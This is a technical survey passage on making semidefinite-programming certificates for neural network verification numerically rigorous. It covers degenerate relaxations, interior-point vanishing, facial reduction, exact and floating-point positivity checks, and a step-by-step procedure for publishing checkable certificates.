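It is PSD only if ν = −1. With ν = −1 + 10⁻¹², Z has a negative eigenvalue for every d. In a deeper network, the row also contains the entry −½λₖw for each neuron k that this neuron feeds with weight w, so those λₖ must be zero as well. This removes the only constraint that limits those neurons from above.

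A verifier can avoid the problem by keeping y(v − y) = 0 alongside the equation, or by substituting v for y. Fazlyab and colleagues' form keeps a λ for every neuron, so a large enough d always allows a positive definite Z when the input set is a box. The repair still works because it adds τ to the diagonal.

### A moment matrix that can never be positive definite

Some inputs cannot vary, such as pixels outside the patch that an attacker controls. Suppose one such input is fixed at x = 0, y = ReLU(x), and the claim is y ≤ d. The input constraint is −x² ≥ 0, so G₁₁ = 0 in every admissible moment matrix G. This zero on the diagonal forces G₁₂ = 0, and since G₂₂ = G₁₂, y must also be 0. The moment problem gives the correct maximum, 0, but every admissible G is singular.

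On the multiplier side, no certificate reaches d = 0. The corner entry of Z would be 0 while the entry beside it is −(1 + ν + η)/2, which is never 0. For every positive d, however, there is a proof:

    d − y = (1/4d)(x − y)² + (1/4d)(y − 2d)² + (1/4d)(−x²) + (1/2d)·y(x − y).

The multipliers are γ = 1/(4d) and λ = 1/(2d), so they grow without limit as the bound improves. At d = 10⁻⁶ they are 250,000 and 500,000. The proof is still valid, because weak duality does not require strict feasibility.

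Z is not hard to check here. Doubling both multipliers makes it positive definite. If we then scale the rows and columns so that every diagonal entry is 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.13 for every positive d.

The problem is harder for the solver than for the checker. Every point on the central path needs a positive definite G, but no such G is admissible. Equivalently, raising γ increases log det Z without increasing d, so the penalized problem has no minimum. The answer is also very sensitive to tolerances. Relaxing x² ≤ 0 to x² ≤ 10⁻⁸ raises the largest possible y from 0 to 10⁻⁴.

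The example is typical. Drusvyatskiy and Wolkowicz (2017), in *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization*, show that for a feasible moment problem with a finite optimal value, the set of optimal multipliers is nonempty and bounded exactly when the problem is strictly feasible and its equations are independent. They also bound the size of the multipliers by a constant divided by the distance to infeasibility, which is the smallest change in the data that makes the problem infeasible. If a change of 10⁻⁹ is enough, optimal multipliers can be around 10⁹.

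A theorem of the alternative explains why. For a problem in the standard form, *Singularity degree of non-facially exposed faces* (2022) states that exactly one of the following is true: some admissible G is positive definite, or some combination Σ vᵢAᵢ of the constraint matrices is PSD and nonzero while Σ vᵢbᵢ = 0. So if the moment matrix G is always singular, the user can add that combination to Z, making Z more positive without changing the bound. The same holds with the roles of G and Z swapped. Where y had no quadratic term, no constraint limited its entry G₂₂ from above.

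### Rigorous bounds for ill-posed problems

Jansson (2005), in *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems*, ran tests on problems whose matrix variable is always singular. The Equicut problem is to split a graph's nodes into two equal halves while minimizing the total weight of the edges between them. Its relaxation requires the entries of the PSD matrix X to add up to zero, so X maps the all-ones vector to zero. An arbitrarily small change to the right-hand sides of the constraints can make the relaxation infeasible.

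Jansson's bound has the same form as the general theorem behind the repair, but multiplies by the number of negative eigenvalues of the slack matrix instead of the full matrix size. It doesn't require strict feasibility, only an upper bound on the eigenvalues of X, which is n for a cut problem on n nodes. On graphs with 100 to 600 nodes, the relative differences between the rigorous bounds and the solver's were between 2×10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. For the largest graph, the solve took 131 seconds and the check took 2.7 seconds. The solver had stopped with a warning about slow progress on that graph, but its multipliers still gave a tight bound.

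A rigorous lower bound remains valid when a problem is nearly degenerate, but it may be loose. Jansson also gives a family of 3 × 3 problems that have optimal value −1/2 for every δ > 0 but no admissible matrix at δ = 0. One of the optimal multipliers is −1/(4δ). At δ = 10⁻³, the solver found the right value. At δ = 10⁻⁵, where that multiplier should be −25,000, the solver returned −0.770 and −0.646 for the two sides without a warning. The rigorous lower bound was −0.646, which is valid but about 0.15 too low.

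Such problems are common outside verification. Jansson cites a finding by Ordóñez and Freund that 71 percent of the linear programs in NETLIB, a standard collection, are ill-posed.

### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

The main evidence for neural networks comes from *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, in which Ueda, Kobayashi, Sato and Nakata coined the term "interior-point vanishing". To measure how far from singular the moment matrix G can be, they solved a second SDP for each verification problem, maximizing μ over all admissible G for which G − μI is PSD. A positive optimum means that the relaxation is strictly feasible.

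The networks were fully connected, with 2 to 16 layers of 20 ReLU neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. There were 50 problems for each depth and dataset, from ten images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels and five training seeds. Presolve bounds came from α-CROWN, a fast linear-bound verifier, and every neuron whose upper bound was zero was removed. The solver, SDPA-GMP, used 512 bits of precision. "Solved" is the share of runs that ended with a guarantee of optimality. The averages cover only those runs, but the source also reports averages at 16 layers, where it lists no runs as solved.

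| Layers | MNIST: solved | MNIST: average largest μ | Fashion-MNIST: solved | Fashion-MNIST: average largest μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1×10⁻⁵ | 100% | 5.8×10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7×10⁻⁶ | 100% | 4.9×10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1×10⁻⁸ | 98% | 1.6×10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5×10⁻⁹ | 94% | 5.0×10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.1×10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | −2.6×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8.3×10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | −6.9×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 0% | −1.2×10⁻⁹ | 0% | −9.4×10⁻¹⁰ |

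Ueda and colleagues conclude that strict feasibility is lost from about ten layers on, but their experiment cannot distinguish an empty interior from a very thin one. On MNIST, μ falls by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two layers, and continuing that trend would give about 1.5×10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers. The solver returned a negative value there. Since the true optimum cannot be negative, the solver's error was at least 4×10⁻¹⁰, which is larger than the extrapolated μ. Without the ReLU equations, the average μ stayed positive through 16 layers, where it was 6×10⁻¹⁶. The distinction hardly matters for a double-precision solver, because μ is far below its tolerance either way.

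One direct way to prove strict feasibility is to average matrices built from runs of the network. Each run ξ gives an admissible matrix ξξᵀ, and averages of admissible matrices are admissible. If the runs for a sample of inputs span the whole space, the average of their matrices is positive definite. For the neuron on [−1, 1], the inputs −1, 0 and 1 suffice. The method fails if some neuron is always active or always inactive, since its output is then a fixed linear combination of other entries of ξ.

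The same paper tests four larger networks from earlier verification work, with 100 neurons per layer, on one problem each. The values were 1.1×10⁻⁴, 5.3×10⁻⁵ and −1.3×10⁻⁵ for three two-layer networks and −1.8×10⁻⁴ for one with nine layers. Ueda and colleagues interpret these values as showing the same loss under every training method. But these runs used the ordinary double-precision solver, and the negative values show that its errors were about as large as the quantity it was measuring.

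### Inactive neurons, small weights and presolve bounds

Ueda and colleagues give three explanations, one of which is inactive neurons. With presolve bounds l and u, the relaxation requires G's entry for y² to be at most (l + u) times its entry for y, minus lu. If u = 0 and l ≤ 0, the entry for y² is zero and G is singular. They add that no fast method finds all inactive neurons, so some will remain.

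That last step has a gap, because it needs u = 0 and an undetected inactive neuron has a computed upper bound above zero. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 2) is never active on [−1, 1], yet its relaxation has a positive definite moment matrix for any computed u > 0. When l = 0, however, the entry for y² is at most u². A neuron with an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ therefore limits μ to at most 10⁻⁸, which makes the interior thinner but does not make it empty.

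The second explanation is a theorem about weights. Let w̃ hold a neuron's weights and bias, and let T bound the sum of the diagonal entries of G for the layer before. The ReLU equation makes the entries for y² and yv equal, and the entry for yv is at most the geometric mean of those for y² and v². Hence the entry for y² is at most that for v², which is at most (1 + T)‖w̃‖². No eigenvalue of G can be smaller than all of them and still exceed a diagonal entry, so

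    μ ≤ (1 + T)‖w̃‖²   for every neuron.

For the input layer, T is (‖x̄‖ + ρ√n)², where x̄ is the image, n is its number of pixels and ρ is the permitted change per pixel. For each later layer, T is (1 + the previous layer's T) times the sum of the squares of the layer's weights and biases.

The theorem is correct but explains little of the decline. Since 1 + T is at least 1, the limit is never below the smallest ‖w̃‖². The limit could account for the value of 3.5×10⁻⁹ at eight layers only if some neuron's weights and bias, taken as one vector, had a length below 6×10⁻⁵.

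The presolve bounds are a third possible cause. Removing them from all hidden layers raised the average μ at eight layers from about 4×10⁻⁹ to 1.6×10⁻⁸, while removing the ReLU equations changed little at that depth. Ueda and colleagues argue that SDP verifiers inherited the bounds from linear relaxations, which cannot describe a ReLU without them.

### Five remedies and what their proofs establish

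The paper then tries five changes to the relaxation on 35 networks trained on full-size MNIST images, using the double-precision solver SDPA. It compares them with two earlier methods, SDP-IP (the original moment relaxation) and LayerSDP (which splits the matrix by layers and adds linear constraints). A problem counts as solved if the two objective values differ by less than 10⁻⁶. All seven methods solved every problem for networks with two or four layers.

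| Method | 6 layers | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-IP | 100% | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | 100% | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-SDP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| LeakySDP | 98% | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| D-Scale | 100% | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | 100% | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| B-Remove | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

B-Remove deletes the presolve bounds on hidden layers. This only enlarges the set of admissible matrices, so any bound it proves also holds for the original network. The user also doesn't have to prove the presolve bounds. Its successes alone account for the paper's headline figure that the new methods solve 88 percent of the problems earlier ones could not.

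ε-SDP lets each ReLU equation fail by up to ε = 0.01. The real network still satisfies the loosened constraints, so the proof carries over. In terms of multipliers, the method minimizes d + ε Σ|λⱼ|, which discourages the huge multipliers that come with a thin interior. A true ReLU satisfies its equation exactly, so the user can drop the penalty afterwards and claim d itself. Ueda and colleagues report a relatively large loss of precision for ε-SDP, and this step would recover part of it.

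LeakySDP replaces y ≥ 0 by y ≥ αv with α = 0.01, and y(v − y) = 0 by y(v − y) ≥ 0. A ReLU satisfies both, so these proofs are valid too. They also convert into ordinary DeepSDP certificates, because y − αv = (1 − α)y + α(y − v).

D-Scale multiplies the rows and columns of the matrices by positive numbers taken from the presolve bounds. Like Rump's scaling, this does not affect whether Z is PSD, and the multipliers stay the same. Scaling introduces its own rounding errors, so the final check should use the unscaled Z.

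W-Scale divides the weights and biases of each layer by the smallest ‖w̃‖ in that layer, and multiplies the output layer by all these factors. With the formula as printed, this can change the output unless the biases are zero, although the paper says that it does not. An example is the network y = ReLU(2x), z = ReLU(y − 1) with output z and x between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the output is 1. After the scaling, y becomes x, so z is 0 for every input, and a verifier could prove the false claim that the output never exceeds 0. To preserve the output, one has to divide each bias by the product of all factors up to and including its own layer's, and leave the output bias unchanged.

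The results for B-Remove are most relevant to DeepSDP, whose basic form has no presolve bounds on hidden neurons either. They also suggest that μ is a poor predictor of solver failure. On the small images, the average μ without presolve bounds was already −4×10⁻¹⁰ at 12 layers, yet B-Remove solved every 12-layer problem on the full-size images.

The paper finds that B-Remove loses little precision, but only on problems that all methods solved, and almost none of these involve networks with more than eight layers. Some of the unsolved problems may still be provable. The experiments did not repair the bounds from the failed runs, and Jansson's largest graph shows that a stalled solver can still produce good multipliers.

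### Degenerate certificates for polynomial inequalities

The stronger case against numerical certificates concerns the side that contains the proof. Monniaux studied how to show that polynomial inequalities P₁ ≥ 0, …, Pₙ ≥ 0 contradict one another. A certificate consists of sums of squares Q₀, …, Qₙ with

    Q₀ + Q₁P₁ + … + QₙPₙ = −1.

As in other sum-of-squares proofs, the coefficients on both sides must match exactly. The matrices that satisfy this condition form an affine subspace, and the PSD matrices in it may all lie in a lower-dimensional part of it. If they do, rounding almost always moves the solution out of that part, no matter how many digits are kept.

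One of the examples starts from y² ≥ 2 and y⁴ ≤ 1, which plainly contradict each other, and replaces y by 3a + b + 1. The search then has three unknown numbers, and every solution satisfies α₂ = 9α₁ − 10. Two solvers, SDPA and DSDP, gave up although (2, 8, 79) is a solution. Once Monniaux had substituted the equation, leaving two unknowns, numerical solving worked. Another example contains the block

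    ⎡ 7 + β    α − 5  ⎤
    ⎣ α − 5   −7 − β  ⎦

whose diagonal entries are negatives of each other, so only α = 5 and β = −7 make it PSD. In general, finding the hidden equations can be as hard as solving the whole problem exactly, and Monniaux concluded in 2009 that the approach was impractical.

In *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases*, Monniaux and Corbineau (2011) use the LLL lattice algorithm to look for a short integer vector that the solver's nearly singular matrix maps almost to zero. They assume that the exact solution maps this vector exactly to zero, shrink the problem with rational linear algebra, and solve again. If this assumption is wrong, the method can miss a solution, as happened on problems with 3,000 or more unknowns, but a final exact check prevents false proofs. The method found certificates, some of them megabytes long, for all 14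 problems that John Harrison's program had failed on.

When the inputs form a box, basic DeepSDP avoids this degeneracy at every d above d* because every variable has its own squared term. Monniaux's problem would return if a verifier added variables that depend on others, such as one equal to a + b/3, without giving them quadratic constraints.

### Facial reduction and variable elimination

Facial reduction removes this kind of singularity by shrinking the matrix. For the moment side, Drusvyatskiy and Wolkowicz describe the procedure as follows.

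1. Find a nonzero PSD matrix U = Σ vᵢAᵢ with Σ vᵢbᵢ = 0. Every admissible G then satisfies U • G = 0.
2. Compute a matrix V whose columns span the vectors that U maps to zero. Every admissible G has the form VHVᵀ with a smaller PSD matrix H.
3. Rewrite the problem in terms of H, and repeat until no such U exists.

For the fixed pixel, the constraints x² ≤ 0 and y² = xy give U the quadratic form x² − xy + y². This is positive unless x = y = 0, so only the constant entry of ξ remains. The slack matrix reduces to the single number d, and d = 0 now has a certificate.

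Step 1 is difficult because U must be exactly PSD and its cost exactly zero. If a computation shows only that U • G ≤ 10⁻¹², entries of G could still be as large as 10⁻⁶, so deleting them is not justified. Finding U generally means solving another SDP, and Sekiguchi and Waki (2016), in *Perturbation Analysis of Singular Semidefinite Programs and Its Applications to Control Problems*, list finding it numerically as one of the method's difficulties. SDPs can also need many rounds of facial reduction, whereas linear programs need at most one. Ueda and colleagues did not try facial reduction for these reasons.

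U can often be found from known structure without a search. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) builds the smaller matrix from linear equations that all feasible points satisfy. This restores strict feasibility if the equations describe the smallest affine subspace containing those points. For neural networks, obvious candidate equations are x = l for a fixed input, y = 0 for an inactive neuron, and y = v for an active one.

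Variable elimination uses the same equations directly. If ξ = Tζ for a shorter vector ζ, the user replaces Z by TᵀZT, which is PSD whenever Z is and sometimes when Z is not. An exact proof needs a rigorous bound showing that the neuron never switches, and exact entries for T. Those entries are sums of products of weights, so with single-precision weights, each further layer of active neurons adds at least 24 binary digits to their length.

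The user can avoid the long fractions by keeping y and adding the constraint (y − v)² = 0 with a multiplier κ. If TᵀZT is positive definite, a large enough κ makes the full Z positive definite. The drawback is that the moment matrices are singular. *Relaxations of KKT Conditions do not Strengthen Finite RLT and SDP-RLT Bounds* (2025) proves that in relaxations which multiply linear equations by every variable, a single equation gives all moment matrices a common nonzero vector that they map to zero. This may make the problem harder to solve, but the finished certificate is easier to check.

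Facial reduction can also shrink Z, as described earlier for tight relaxations. The polynomial version in *Facial reduction for exact polynomial sum of squares decompositions* (2018) needs the exact zeros of the polynomial, and computing them symbolically can be the slowest step. For DeepSDP, facial reduction is worth the effort only for a claim at exactly d*.

### The measurement that is missing

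Ueda and colleagues measured how positive definite G can be. Whether a certificate passes a check depends on how positive definite Z can be, and no published experiment seems to have measured that. The experiment would be simple. For each network and safety property, compute d*, fix a back-off t, and solve

    maximize μ   subject to   Z − μI PSD at d = d* + t,

with the usual signs on the multipliers. The solver need not be accurate. Rump's test turns any multipliers it returns into a proven lower limit on the best μ, and t/tr(G*) gives an approximate upper limit.

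The current estimates are too far apart to be useful. For ten layers of 20 neurons, 25 inputs, activations around 1 and t = 0.001, the upper limit on μ is about 4×10⁻⁶. The construction that guarantees a positive definite Z divides the λ's by roughly the square of the weight matrix's norm from one layer to the next. With a norm of 2, they shrink by a factor of 4 per layer, or about a million over ten layers. If the best margins shrank as fast, μ would be about 4×10⁻¹², slightly below Rump's constant for a matrix of that size. Scaling the rows and columns might recover much of the difference.

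The results should cover several depths, with and without presolve bounds, and give the full distribution, because an average would hide the properties that fail. The back-off should also reflect how much slack each property has, which is the distance between d* and the safety threshold. If that distance is zero or negative, no choice of arithmetic will produce a proof from this relaxation. If it is positive, the ratio of μ to the error the check allows for would show how often a margin-based check succeeds.

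## What each check costs and what it takes on trust

An eigenvalue test shows only that Z is PSD. The safety proof also requires that every constraint holds for the network and that Z comes from the network's actual weights. If either condition fails, a false claim can pass even an exact test.

### Presolve bounds

Many SDP verifiers compute an upper bound u on each neuron's output y and add the constraint y(u − y) ≥ 0. For any positive u,

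    u − y = (1/u)(y − u)² + (1/u)·y(u − y),

so the claim y ≤ u has an exact certificate whether or not u is correct. If the true maximum is 1 and the presolve returns 0.9, every check described so far accepts y ≤ 0.9.

Rounding causes much smaller errors. If y can exceed u by δ, the term κ(y − l)(u − y), where κ is the multiplier, can fall to about −κ(u − l)δ. In the earlier example with layers of 100 neurons, the rounding error of one layer was at most 1.1×10⁻¹³ per neuron in double precision and 6.1×10⁻⁵ in single precision. With errors of that size in the bounds of 400 neurons, and κ and u − l equal to 1, the final claim could be wrong by 4×10⁻¹¹ in double precision or 0.024 in single precision. The error grows in proportion to the multipliers.

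In the DeepSDP experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which pushes the input box through the network layer by layer. This method is rigorous only with outward rounding. PyTorch doesn't let a program control the rounding direction on a GPU, but the program can widen each interval by a proven bound on the layer's rounding error. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own computations. Bounds taken from such tools therefore need a separate check.

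*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* lets a verifier reuse a bound elsewhere in its search only if the bound comes with a rational certificate. Reusing two bounds for each of 400 neurons therefore requires 800 certificates.

Errors in the bounds matter less for B², because the repair multiplies B² by τ. With τ = 10⁻⁸, an error of 1 in B² changes the claim by 10⁻⁸. A certificate with enough back-off doesn't use B² at all, and basic DeepSDP needs no bounds on hidden neurons. Leaving out the hidden-neuron bounds is the simplest remedy if the relaxation can still prove the claim without them.

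### Building Z from the weights

Without the repeated nonlinearities, an entry of Z that links two neurons is a single product of a multiplier and a weight. The last row and column, which correspond to the constant 1, contain sums over many neurons.

If y = ReLU(wx) with w = 1 + 10⁻⁹ and x between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 1.000000001. A program that builds Z in single precision rounds w to 1 and obtains the exact certificate for y ≤ 1. For a 403 × 403 matrix with entries around 1, the same rounding could shift an eigenvalue by up to 2.4×10⁻⁵, and the bound by B² times as much.

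Rump's test for interval matrices accounts for this error. *Simulating the quantum switch with quantum circuits is computationally hard* (2024) uses the same idea for matrices with symbolic entries, where exact factorization can take too long.

No error bound covers programming mistakes, such as a transposed weight matrix or biases from an older version of the network. Running the network on random inputs and evaluating both sides of the identity behind the safety proof catches many of these mistakes with little computation. The two sides should agree up to rounding, and no constraint term should be clearly negative.

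### Neurons wrongly marked as always active

If a neuron's incoming value v is never negative, then y = v, and the multiplier ν of y − v may have either sign. Fazlyab and colleagues use this to tighten their bounds. They also drop the sign condition on η for neurons that are always inactive, and on the multiplier linking two neurons that are both always active or both always inactive. Wrongly marking one neuron as always active or always inactive can therefore remove several sign conditions.

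Consider a network with two neurons and x between −1 and 1:

    y₁ = ReLU(x),   y₂ = ReLU(x + 1),   f(x) = y₁ − y₂ + 1

The neuron y₂ is always active. If the presolve wrongly marks y₁ as active too, the identity

    0 − f(x) = −1·(y₁ − x) + 1·(y₂ − (x + 1))

becomes a certificate for f(x) ≤ 0. Here Z is the zero matrix, which exact elimination accepts. But f(−1) = 1. A checker that reads the list of active neurons from the certificate would accept the multiplier −1 and the false claim.

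Rounding alone causes a smaller error. In double precision, (1 − 2⁻⁵⁵) − 1 gives 0, although the exact result is negative, so a neuron whose lower bound is −2⁻⁵⁵ may be wrongly marked as always active. If the true lower bound is −δ, then y − v is at most δ, and a negative ν makes the claim wrong by at most |ν|δ. The user can add this amount to the bound, or mark a neuron as always active only if its lower bound, rounded down, is at least zero.

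### An error in the constraints themselves

The constraints can also be mathematically wrong, as happened in LipSDP. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, which is related to DeepSDP and bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it.

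For two inputs, let Δvᵢ and Δyᵢ be the differences in neuron i's incoming value and output. The most accurate version of LipSDP assumed that every pair of neurons satisfies

    (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)((Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this with a network that approximates the cosine function:

    y₁ = tanh(−x − 1),   y₂ = tanh(−x + 1),   f(x) = y₂ − y₁ − 0.5

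Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output falls from 1.02 to 0.46, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 0.56. LipSDP claims that the constant is at most √ρ if a certain matrix is PSD. With a multiplier of 1 for the pair of neurons and no others, that matrix is

    ⎡ ρ   0   0 ⎤
    ⎢ 0   1  −1 ⎥
    ⎣ 0  −1   1 ⎦

The matrix is PSD for every ρ ≥ 0, so the method can wrongly certify any Lipschitz bound, however small. An exact check accepts the matrix. Rump's test rejects this singular matrix, but it can still accept a false bound. With ρ = 0.01 and an extra multiplier of 0.005 for each neuron, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.003, and the test accepts a Lipschitz bound of 0.1.

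The constraint fails because two neurons can respond differently to the same change. When x moves from 0 to 1, both incoming values fall by 1, but the outputs fall by 0.20 and 0.76. The left side of the supposed inequality is then about −0.31.

The counterexample doesn't affect DeepSDP. DeepSDP's constraint for repeated nonlinearities looks similar but compares two neurons in a single run, where the inequality holds.

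The original experiments did not expose the error. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues reported that the bounds from this version almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which would normally suggest that they were accurate. Pauli and colleagues corrected the method by allowing only one nonnegative multiplier per neuron, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP in this form. Testing the constraint on random pairs of inputs would have exposed the error. Formal proofs of the constraints, like those of Khalife and colleagues for individual activation functions, rule out such errors.

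### JET and sound interval solving

A verifier can also control rounding at every step and use no matrix inequalities. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a paper by Tsao and Talbot for a July 2026 workshop, presents JET, a solver that does this on CPUs and GPUs. JET stores each input and activation as an interval with outward rounding, and searches for an input that violates the safety condition.

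JET narrows the intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the violated condition. If a box of inputs is not yet empty and its midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the widest input interval and repeats the process on both halves. It reports the network safe only if every box is eventually empty. If boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ remain, it reports "unknown".

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the 100 problems in SAT-ReLU, a benchmark with known answers and small networks with one hidden layer. They limited each run to five minutes and switched off the attacks that verifiers often use to find counterexamples before the main search.

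| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU (each) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU (each) | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The existing verifiers returned "safe" 11 times, and five of these answers were wrong, all on the same two problems. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but they did not rule out other causes, for instance by repeating the runs in higher precision. The nine problems tested are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. In the 2025 verification competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on the full benchmark.

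JET made no mistakes, but it decided only two problems, and both had counterexamples, so it proved no network safe. The paper gives no running times beyond the five-minute limit. Tsao and Talbot blame PyRAT's timeouts on the CPU on frequent changes of the processor's rounding mode, which also suggests that rounding control is slow. An SDP certificate needs outward rounding only for the presolve bounds and the entries of Z, and proven error bounds can replace it there.

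### Time, margin and trusted code

The table compares the four remedies for an n × n matrix. The largest examples come from different kinds of problems, so they don't show the limits of each method.

| Remedy | Operations | Largest example | Margin lost | Code to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | A few factorizations, about n³/3 each | 20 million variables, quantum chemistry | τB² in the bound | Eigenvalue bound, interval arithmetic, bounds behind B² |
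| Floating-point test | One factorization, about n³/3 | 90,449 rows, sparse | Eigenvalue margin of about 2×10⁻¹¹ for 403 rows | Cholesky routine, error constant, processor's rounding |
| Exact check | About n³/3 with long fractions, or twice that with an approximate factor | Norm of a 512 × 3,072 layer, tens of hours | None with full elimination; about n²u with an approximate factor | Integer arithmetic |
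| Machine-checked checker | Same as the test it runs, but slower | 210 rows, 502 seconds in 2017 | Same as the test it runs | Proof assistant, theorem statement, any processor arithmetic used |

All four also depend on the constraints and on the code that builds Z, unless a machine-checked proof covers those too.

No published figures appear to exist for any of these remedies on a DeepSDP certificate. SDP-FO repaired bounds for networks with about 10,000 activations, but without a proven eigenvalue bound. The 210-row example concerns a polynomial of degree 12 in four variables. The exact example concerns a neural network, but it only bounds the norm of one weight matrix rather than checking a whole SDP certificate.

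The floating-point test takes far less time than the solve. For 403 rows, the factorization needs about 2×10⁷ operations. Each interior-point step solves a dense system for the 1,202 multipliers, which takes about 6×10⁸ operations, and a solve usually needs dozens of steps.

Memory can be a tighter limit for large networks. Rump's test took 59 and 101 seconds for two sparse matrices with 90,449 rows on a 1.2 GHz laptop, mostly because the laptop ran out of memory and used its disk. The matrices averaged fewer than 50 nonzero entries per row. A dense matrix of that size would fill 65 gigabytes. *大規模疎行列の正定値性の保証法*, by Ogita, Rump and Oishi, adapts the test to factorize large sparse matrices in blocks.

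Murray's work gives the closest comparison of exact and floating-point checking for neural networks. A number s bounds the norm of a weight matrix M exactly when s²I − MMᵀ is PSD. The earlier exact certifier by Murray, Tobler and Syeda needed tens of hours to compute such a bound for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Murray moved the large matrix products to double precision and added a proven bound on their rounding errors. Computing the bounds for the whole network then took 19.5 seconds, and they agreed with the exact ones to within a relative difference of 3.5×10⁻¹¹. Part of the speedup came from using a 512-row product instead of a 3,072-row one.

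This faster certifier requires more trust in its code. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray tested its real-arithmetic part on three networks, and the outputs exactly matched those of the verified certifier.

An exact check doesn't require trusting the code that finds the certificate. For a symmetric integer matrix A, *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) uses floating-point Cholesky factorization to choose a triangular integer matrix B with no zeros on its diagonal. Much as in the exact check with an approximate factor, the checker then compares each diagonal entry of BABᵀ with the rest of its row. Because this comparison uses exact arithmetic, a badly chosen B can make the check fail but can't make it pass wrongly.

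Formal verification can also cover the program that runs the check. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes several examples. LAProof, the library behind Murray's proofs, contains error bounds for matrix products and connects one of its routines to C code. FloVer, which checks rounding-error certificates, has a formal correctness proof and a version compiled with a verified compiler. A DeepSDP checker could use the same tools, but it would also need a formal proof that its constraints hold for the network.

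### From solver output to a certificate others can check

The following procedure turns a DeepSDP solution into files that someone else can check without the solver.

1. Write the deployed weights and biases to `network.json` as exact fractions. Put the input box, the vector c and the safety threshold in `property.json`. A classifier with ten classes needs nine conditions, one for each wrong class, and a separate certificate for each.
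2. Leave out presolve bounds on hidden neurons if the relaxation can prove the claim without them. Otherwise compute them with outward rounding and store them in `bounds.json` with their linear certificates. Mark a neuron as always active only if its certified lower bound is at least zero.
3. Minimize d. Then fix d between that minimum and the threshold, and solve again for the multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of Z as large as possible.
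4. Set multipliers with the wrong sign to zero, round the others to about ten decimal places, and write them to `multipliers.json` together with d. Discard the solver's slack matrix.
5. Build Z from these files, and evaluate the identity on a few hundred random inputs to look for programming mistakes.
6. Run Rump's test on Z, allowing for rounding in its entries. If it passes, set τ to zero. If it fails, find a small τ for which Z + τI passes, and compute B² from rigorous bounds. Add τ, B² and the repaired bound d + τB² to `multipliers.json`, and the bounds behind B² to `bounds.json`. If the repaired bound exceeds the threshold, return to step 3 with a larger back-off or a more accurate solver.
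7. For a proof that doesn't depend on floating-point arithmetic, save an approximate Cholesky factor of Z + τI in `factor.bin` and run the exact check. The file takes about 0.65 megabytes for 403 rows and 400 megabytes for 10,000.
8. Compute the correction ρ for rounding in the deployed network. Record it in `deployment.json` with the number format, software and hardware it assumes. Confirm that d + τB² + ρ does not exceed the threshold.
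9. Publish all these files with the checker's source code, `check.py`, and a cryptographic hash of each file. The checker should contain the constraints and sign rules itself, build Z from `network.json`, and treat a neuron as always active only after checking the certificate for its lower bound.
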